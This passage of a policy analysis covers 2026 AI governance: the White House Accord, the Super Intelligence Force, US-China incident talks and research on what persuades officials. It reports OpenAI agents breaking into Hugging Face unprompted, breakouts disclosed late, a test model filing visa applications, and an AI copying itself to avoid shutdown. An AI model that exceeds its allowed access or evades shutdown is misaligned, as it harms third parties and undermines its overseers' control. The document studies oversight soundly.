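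OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, whereas Mythos had broken into networks that spring because testers told it to. The attack, unlike the Mythos tests, is therefore evidence about whether developers can control their systems. It was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. Companies' slowness to notice or admit such incidents was perhaps more worrying. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

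The alarm reached a much larger public on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, Business Standard reported. He wrote that the people doing this work believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times.

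Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human interests, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Carlsmith had given a similar figure in 2022, but for a catastrophe by 2070. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another member of the alignment team, then said he had resigned two weeks earlier because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

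In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to establish international safeguards so that countries could slow automated AI research together. In September, some of their employers moved towards the same position. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its work on the most advanced models and hoped that others would too. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Financial Express (2026) reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday.

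In 2023, Rishi Sunak had cited warnings from AI developers as a reason to act. Trump now had stronger warnings of the same kind, from people who had worked on the systems and from the heads of rival companies, as well as an actual incident.

### Trump's answers

As Trump was leaving Dallas on 10 September, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that America would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. That week he told another reporter it was "going to be fine" because "we'll always have something to stop them".

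The gear is the closest Trump came to an argument about the risk, and he presumably meant that people can always switch a machine off. Coxon told CBS News that this wouldn't work, because an AI system is code and could copy itself to other computers before anyone unplugged it. The Hugging Face attack lends some support to both men. OpenAI did contain its agents, but the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI didn't trace it to its agents until 20 July, so for that week nobody knew that they should switch them off.

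On 14 September Trump went further, writing on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He said the critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, and that those people might be politicians or China.

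During the call he also said that "we have to be careful" and do things "prudently", though this didn't mean stopping an industry. IBTimes UK presented the remark as a concession about AI in general, but Financial Express reported that he was talking about data centres. If so, he conceded nothing about the risk of extinction.

Trump's answer in Dallas was dismissal on the scale of public positions, and his call to Huang was ridicule. By calling the warnings a hoax, he accused the people who gave them of deliberate deception. That accusation fits the facts poorly. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, and AI shares fell after the company heads called for a slowdown, which would be an unlikely result of a marketing campaign. Trump could have argued instead that they were sincere but wrong.

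Trump's argument about China needs a fuller answer, because a rival that didn't slow down would eventually catch up. But a country a year ahead could spend a few months checking its models and still be ahead, so the larger the lead he claimed, the weaker his case against a short delay. On 29 September he told executives at the White House that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That assumes the winner can control what it has built, which Coxon and Hubinger doubted.

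### Why policy still moved

Some members of Congress from both parties wanted to regulate AI despite the president's scepticism. In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the Frontier Act. It would place independent government auditors inside AI laboratories and create a federal "kill switch" for shutting down AI agents in an emergency. Its supporters included Bernie Sanders, from the left of the Senate, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida. Three senators were working on a separate bill to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions.

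A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies were putting less effort into convincing Trump of the danger than into working with lawmakers on possible regulation. The source said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned in the administration about an intelligence explosion.

On the day of the call to Huang, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Trump might meet AI executives within about a week to discuss the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play in that". So preparations for what became the White House Accord had probably begun while the president was denying that there was a problem, though this is inferred from the timing and no official is known to have confirmed it. A voluntary agreement would have suited him, since it gave him an answer to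 Congress without a new law or an admission that Coxon was right.

### The dialogue with China

Trump had signalled some interest in agreeing AI guardrails with China when he visited Beijing in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Xi Jinping came to Washington on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

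The incident channel may be the more useful of the two. If an agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick message might prevent retaliation, but only if American officials already knew whose agent it was, and in July OpenAI would have needed at least a week to tell them.

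Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had urged Trump in January 2025 to work with Xi on AI. Trump agreed to something narrower than the global framework Sullivan had in mind, and neither country is known to have promised to slow down or restrict anything. The agreement was also compatible with the administration's earlier position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had rejected global governance of AI, which talks between two governments don't involve.

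### AI becomes "super intelligence"

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The rule applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

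Trump's order did not change any rules about how companies build or test AI. The Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reproduces the order in full, described it as an attempt to improve AI's public image. Trump said its purpose was to reflect AI's "limitless opportunities", and he mentioned no dangers.

For now the new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that scores loan applications. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

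Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under the order, officials warning about such a system have to use the same term they use for a spam filter. In American policy documents from the autumn of 2026, "super intelligence" may therefore refer to nothing more advanced than a chatbot. Kamala Harris's 2023 speech similarly broadened the word "existential", though she did so to draw attention to more harms.

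### The White House Accord, clause by clause

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman. The one-page text starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four layers of "controls and audits".

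The first layer is internal controls. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after deployment. The controls are to cover hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

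That last phrase is the most important in the accord for existential risk. Trump's June order on AI security was aimed at human hackers, but the accord also covers models that break into systems without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Trump signed the accord fifteen days after telling Huang that AI wouldn't be taking over. It is about keeping AI under control, though it doesn't mention extinction.

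The second clause requires each company to have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. This usefully separates the people who check from the people who build, but both groups still work for the same chief executive.

Under the third clause, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Letting AI companies choose their own auditors needn't make the audits worthless, since companies already choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But accounting has agreed standards, a regulator that inspects the auditors, and penalties for executives who certify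 false figures. An AI company that disliked its report could look for a more lenient evaluator the following year.

Finally, each company must name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so a determined committee would have real power. It would have less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors.

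The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it.

The accord carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about the risks.

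The promises might have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has used that power against businesses that broke public promises about privacy. A company that advertised audits it never commissioned might face a similar case. But the commission would have to choose to bring one, and its chairman answers to a president who had just called for "tremendous self-regulation".

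Like Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023, the accord was not enforceable. Its four clauses leave out two of the 2023 promises, to share information about risks with governments and to protect model weights from theft. But it provides for outside auditors and a board committee, which the earlier commitments lacked, and it applies to models during training as well as afterwards. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

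### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a Truth Social post. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

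The wider membership includes people from every side of the spring's arguments. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Carter (2026) also names Bessent in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks, whose phone call stopped the May order, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. Kupor was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped launch a political fund in 2025 to oppose strict AI rules.

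The Force's main product will be a report to Trump within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in overseeing it. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts instead from 15 October, when the members adopted their charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

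According to press accounts of the charter, the Force must plan for AI-related threats to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. The report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a friendly account, describes the mission as confronting these threats without overregulating the industry.

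The charter seems to leave the Force free to recommend compulsory rules, despite an instruction to avoid overregulation that could have ruled out the most useful recommendations. The Force must reportedly examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards, and it would have no reason to do so if it couldn't recommend such a requirement.

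Clayton described the danger as coming mainly from rivals. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because falling behind would increase the risks "particularly from our adversaries". He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has pointed to its risk management methods as a model. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue.

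Kupor sounded more demanding in an interview on 12 October. He said companies must test products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong, and that officials weren't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves.

He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check their findings and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That goes beyond the accord, which gives the government no checking role.

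Kupor also said that companies that believed they were releasing products they couldn't control should take their existing legal duties seriously. He opposed a general slowdown because it wouldn't stop other countries, saying "There is no magical kill switch somewhere." He was talking about foreign competition, but his remark fits awkwardly with the president's confidence in a little gear. If slowing down at home can't stop a dangerous system built abroad, that supports the talks with China at least as much as it supports going faster.

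### Making companies report

The week the Force adopted its charter, its four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reports that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident was far less serious than the extinction risks officials had worried about, but it made the government deal directly with what AI systems do unsupervised.

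The body had little power to back up its stern warning. Trump had abolished Biden's mandatory reporting in January 2025, and the charter's question about a legal duty to notify implies that no general federal duty had replaced it. The members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. They did assign Michael to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and other failures. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord.

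The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The first two subjects had already come up in the spring. The third is the clearest sign that the Force's work extends beyond misuse.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists its six functions. The task force will:

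- organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI
- keep different offices from getting in each other's way
- recommend which cases to pursue first
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies
- take over an earlier AI task force and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation"

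Prosecutors may also have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI. Bracewell expects this to slow investigations and notes that it gives companies' lawyers another office to appeal to.

The memorandum names foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters as those misusing AI. Criminal law is well suited to them but not to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack.

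The fifth function is in tension with the Force's demand for incident reports. The earlier task force existed to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with Trump's policy, and the new one inherits its cases and staff. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents. The Justice Department could therefore challenge a state's reporting requirement while Clayton and his colleagues ask the same companies to report voluntarily.

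Members of the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. IBTimes UK presented the meeting as being about rogue agents that had escaped from tests, and the summer's breakouts were clearly part of the background. But the agenda an administration spokesperson gave Reuters would also cover attacks by human criminals, so the meeting is only moderate evidence of concern about loss of control.

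The members also faced an older problem, the possible lapse of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The law was due to expire in early December unless Congress renewed it. Without that protection, a bank's lawyers might well advise against sharing such information.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December the Force met representatives of the accord's signatories and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. CNA (2026) reports the terms, citing a White House statement.

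| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in force | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

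The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and keep them from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". The White House also said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Dates make a vague promise easier to check. In January, for example, anyone will be able to check whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the dates are no more enforceable than the promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor the next day, still called the accord "nonbinding".

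The order of the dates is also odd. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards take effect, so the auditors will start work with no agreed standard to apply. They could help to write one, but then they would be judging their own work. If the Force's report is due on 1 February, the Force will have only one day after the last deadline to assess whether these measures have worked.

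### Action, or a substitute for it?

Those who think the government was acting on the risk in practice can point to what officials asked for. In the spring, officials wanted to know whether a model could help a hacker. By December, they wanted companies to monitor whether models were aligned and to stop models from entering systems without permission, and they had asked scientists for advice on controlling models. Officials can do all this even while the president calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

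Biden's White House also started with voluntary commitments, which it obtained from the companies in July 2023. Three months later, it turned several of them into mandatory reporting requirements. The accord's line about future laws allows for a similar step, and Kupor has talked about enforcement.

The opposing view is that the accord lets the government avoid imposing binding safeguards. Companies write the controls, choose the auditors and appoint the board committees, and a company that does none of this faces no penalty. Trump could cite the agreement against any law Congress proposed, and his Justice Department was still responsible for challenging state rules. On this view, the measures reassure the public without making anyone safer, and may do harm if lawmakers conclude that the problem is solved.

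On the most important point, the record up to early December better supports the second view, because a company that refused to cooperate would not have to change anything. Biden's order, though limited, required developers to report tests for self-replication, but nothing Trump signed in the autumn of 2026 required them to report anything. The first view is right that officials had widened their concerns, but a government can study the risk of loss of control for a long time without reducing it. How the White House treats a signatory that misses the 31 December deadline, and whether the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, would be better evidence than further statements.

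Trump may not be able to leave the matter to the companies for much longer. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, according to IBTimes UK, and from January they can summon officials and executives to hearings and bring bills to a vote. Trahan, who co-wrote the Frontier Act, has complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, has asked whether it will produce real protections or just publicity. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a compulsory law would need either his signature or the votes of a good number of Republicans.

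## What moves officials, and how much their views change policy

In May 2026 Scott Bessent was alarmed enough about AI to want an executive order, but a phone call from David Sacks helped delay it by twelve days. In September Donald Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, and fifteen days later he signed an agreement on keeping AI systems under control. An official's change of mind may therefore matter less to policy than press accounts of converts suggest. Some political science research on how problems come to a government's attention and what persuades legislators helps explain these cases.

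### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Oil spills and earthquakes are typical examples. Such an event gives people who already wanted a new policy a reason to demand it again. If focusing events drive AI policy, we would expect governments to act soon after an incident, with measures that address the kind of harm it did.

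The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the definition well, and the accord Trump signed that September had a clause about models breaking into systems in unintended ways. Mythos fits poorly, because it hadn't harmed anyone and some officials seem to have heard about it before the public did. The Biden and Sunak governments are a bigger problem for the theory, since both acted in 2023 without an accident to prompt them.

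Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but the loudest reaction in Congress came in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios pointed out that Coxon was a junior employee who had been there four months, and that Dario Amodei and others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years. Within about a day, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Cruz's reaction is stronger evidence of a shift, because some of the others who spoke up that week were already convinced. Ted Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

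John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a better explanation of such delays. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: problems that officials notice; proposals that specialists work on, often for years before anyone asks for them; and politics, which includes elections, changes of staff and the national mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal pushes it through.

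If this account is right, an alarmed government will adopt a measure that someone has already prepared, and that is mostly what happened. The testing agreements of May 2026 extended a scheme from 2024, and Biden's reporting order drew on tests that companies had accepted three months earlier. The 2023 open letter had asked for outside audits, which became part of the White House Accord. The clearest exception is Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which used export law in a way the Commerce Department had never tried.

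Kingdon's model is easy to apply too generously, because after a policy passes, anyone can look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. Its prediction about ready-made proposals is more useful because it could have turned out false.

*Looking through a policy window* applied the idea to the American government's AI agenda. It found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably good at getting attention for their concerns, but that officials added those concerns to a traditional strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 similarly added safety tests of dangerous models to a plan for faster military adoption of AI.

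### What persuades legislators

The best experimental evidence on AI comes from American state legislatures. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted who clicked on further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

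Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and competitive framings did equally well. According to the researchers' summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, one story was about growing competition between America and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

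These percentages are relative to the control group. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for instance, expert information would have raised the number to 64 and a story to 67. Clicking on a link also doesn't show that someone changed their mind, let alone that they would vote for a bill. The researchers ran the experiment in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and it didn't test warnings about extinction. Still, the results make the accounts of Biden's education in AI more believable. His aides remembered him reacting to a cloned voice, fake pictures of himself and a film, and a busy politician could well take as much notice of those as of a technical briefing.

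State legislators' offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy. If the same is true of national officials, newcomers such as Bessent and Andy Burnham should be easier to persuade than people like Sacks who already have a position to defend. This is a guess from a correlation, and cabinet officials may not respond as state legislators' offices did.

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that wasn't about AI but measured an outcome closer to policy, whether legislators cosponsored bills. As he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose which legislators would hear each one. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills he had briefed them on, and so did the colleagues who shared their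 offices.

In the same Niskanen Center programme, Christian Fong described a study of members of Congress who changed committees in the middle of a term. Their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on the new committee's subjects. Legislators seem to follow whichever colleague knows most about a subject. A few well-briefed people could therefore shift a whole administration, as Bessent and Susie Wiles tried to do in their meetings with worried colleagues. The same habit can work against regulation, since Trump presumably also saw Sacks as the person who knew most about AI.

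It is hard to tell how common these changes of view are, because no known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked national officials about extinction. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, includes a survey in its study of state legislatures, but its subject is how AI policy became partisan. Claims about what "Washington" or "Westminster" now believes therefore rest on a few prominent people, who may not be typical.

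### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics in 2023 feared that officials who worried about extinction would neglect the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that argued people should stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with today's risks. If the critics were right, a change of mind about extinction could make policy worse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophic risk raised their concern about it without reducing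 their concern about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to spend on AI. But governments have fixed budgets and limited staff, so a minister who cares about two problems may be able to fund work on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at both policy and public debate and found the charge of distraction largely unsupported, reporting that attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown.

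Present harms can also lose priority for reasons other than concern about extinction, as happened in Britain. Rishi Sunak talked about extinction but still wanted his new institute to examine bias. Bias lost priority later because of Peter Kyle's concern with misuse.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has tried to change lawmakers' minds about extinction by meeting them one at a time. Its policy adviser, García Martínez (2025), wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings attended only by staff. She later reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on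 the Threat from AI* that the number of meetings had doubled.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* put the total at more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. It also reported two debates in the House of Lords and a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign had more than 125 supporters by the end of July 2026 and was led by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is now a member of the Lords.

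Dividing 110 by 200 gives 55%, but that isn't the share of lawmakers a briefing converts, because some supporters may never have had a briefing and others may have agreed with ControlAI before they had one. One listed supporter, Viscount Camrose, was the AI minister in Sunak's government and had therefore already served a prime minister who talked about extinction. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about superintelligence are also probably more open to the subject than those who don't. ControlAI had no comparison group like Zelizer's, and a campaign has an incentive to report its successes. More than 1,600 people sit in the British Parliament and the three devolved legislatures, so 125 supporters are fewer than one in ten.

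Even so, 125 lawmakers signed on to a position that would have sounded eccentric a few years earlier, and some of them also proposed legislation. Eleven MPs from three parties, including two of the campaign's supporters, sponsored an amendment that would have created statutory powers to deal with catastrophic risk from AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment when the post appeared. Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft bill against superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Parliament gives bills of this type very little time.

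The effect on ministers is harder to see. ControlAI says it briefed the prime minister's office. This was almost certainly under Keir Starmer, because the claim appears with a count of parliamentarians lower than the one in the campaign's report for 2025. Starmer's government never introduced a bill on frontier AI. When Burnham warned about loss of control in November 2026, he credited the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories.

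### Comparing the triggers

The table lists six possible triggers, each with the case that fits it best and a case or fact that counts against a simple reading.

| Possible trigger | Best case for it | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstrated capability | Mythos spurred Bessent to act on hacking | Pete Hegseth did not change course after Mythos |
| A trusted adviser | The AI Security Institute briefed Burnham on loss of control | Sacks turned Trump against the May order |
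| Company heads | Sunak cited developers' own warnings in 2023 | Trump heard similar warnings in 2026 and called them a hoax |
| An incident | Bessent named uncontrolled agents as a risk after the Hugging Face attack | Biden and Sunak acted in 2023 without one |
| Public opinion | Voters' unease may have made the accord attractive to Trump | Opinion on AI's pace hardly moved in 2026, while officials did |
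| Rivalry with China | Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents | JD Vance, Sacks and Trump used China as a reason not to slow down |

No single trigger persuaded every official, but they tended to worry about the particular danger someone had presented to them: hackers after Mythos, uncontrolled agents after Hugging Face, and extinction after the 2023 statement. If this pattern holds, even an impressive demonstration of hacking will do little to persuade an official that AI might escape control.

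Unlike the other influences, rivalry with China changed what officials were willing to do more than what they feared. Officials can use it to support almost any policy except doing nothing about China. It gave Bessent a reason to talk to Beijing about keeping powerful models away from hackers, and it gave Trump a reason to reject a slowdown.

### The polls of 2026

Americans were uneasy about AI before Anthropic announced Mythos. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in a poll on 9–11 May, a month after the announcement. In late September, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, it was 64% in a survey of 2,140 people (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

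Small differences between the polls mean little because the pollsters asked slightly different questions. Pew, for example, let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. But the opinion was about as common in February as in September, so it can't by itself explain why the White House did so much more in September. It may have made officials more ready to act once they had another reason.

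The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September survey Labow described, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some Republicans may have followed Trump when he dismissed the warnings, though two polls by different organisations aren't enough to show that.

People also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but most also thought their country must develop it faster than China. When pollsters asked about the government's priorities, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI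 is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The public ranks the dangers of AI much as Trump's officials did. In a poll of 9–13 October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The president calls the view held by that 33% a hoax.

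Trump's ratings on AI were poor. In the September survey, 31% approved of his handling of it and 67% disapproved. The October poll had almost the same result. In a University of Massachusetts poll mentioned by IBTimes UK, 23% said he had handled AI well and 57% said he had handled it poorly.

These numbers put less pressure on the president than they might seem to. In the October poll, 80% of the Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his record on AI. The Democrats had not won over the public either, since 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. But 54% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate it, so many of them must approve of his record on AI while wanting more regulation than he has provided. A voluntary accord that he could describe as a constitution suits these voters fairly well.

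### Did companies spread fear to win favourable rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Critics accuse leading AI developers of exaggerating the danger so that frightened officials will impose rules only rich companies can afford. If the critics are right, the officials who changed their minds were targets of a campaign to protect those developers from competition.

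There is some evidence for it. Sunak cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act, and Burnham had just spoken to two of the same company heads. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting scheme in Trump's May draft. Under that scheme, outside partners chosen by officials and developers would have received new models early, which is valuable to any company chosen. Critics also see it as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", as Axios put it, when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up.

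The industry's disagreement about what it wanted counts against the capture theory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the same draft, and Kahn mentioned reports of attempts to get Vance's staff to object as well. A voluntary scheme is also a poor way to hold anyone back, and Biden's compulsory one had spared nearly every small developer. Both points weaken the possible reply that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in hacking ability and wanted to hold back companies trying to catch up.

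The warnings also hurt the companies considerably. AI-related shares fell, and Anthropic went 18 days without Fable 5. Coxon, who gave the most effective warning of the year, had already left the company. Officials could check claims about hacking against independent tests, but they had no equally good way to check claims about extinction.

Capture helps explain the form policy took. Companies that expect some regulation have good reason to help write a mild version, and the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord were both mild. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. AI policy may have a similar coalition, and the same executive could sometimes have both motives. Officials therefore have a reason to examine the rules companies propose, but they can't tell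 from the companies' motives whether the danger is real.

### Would policy have moved anyway?

An official's change of mind caused a policy only if the policy would have been different without it. We can't observe what the UK government would have done in 2023 if Sunak hadn't been worried about AI, so the next best evidence comes from officials who changed their minds but didn't get the policies they wanted, and from policies that changed under officials who hadn't changed their minds.

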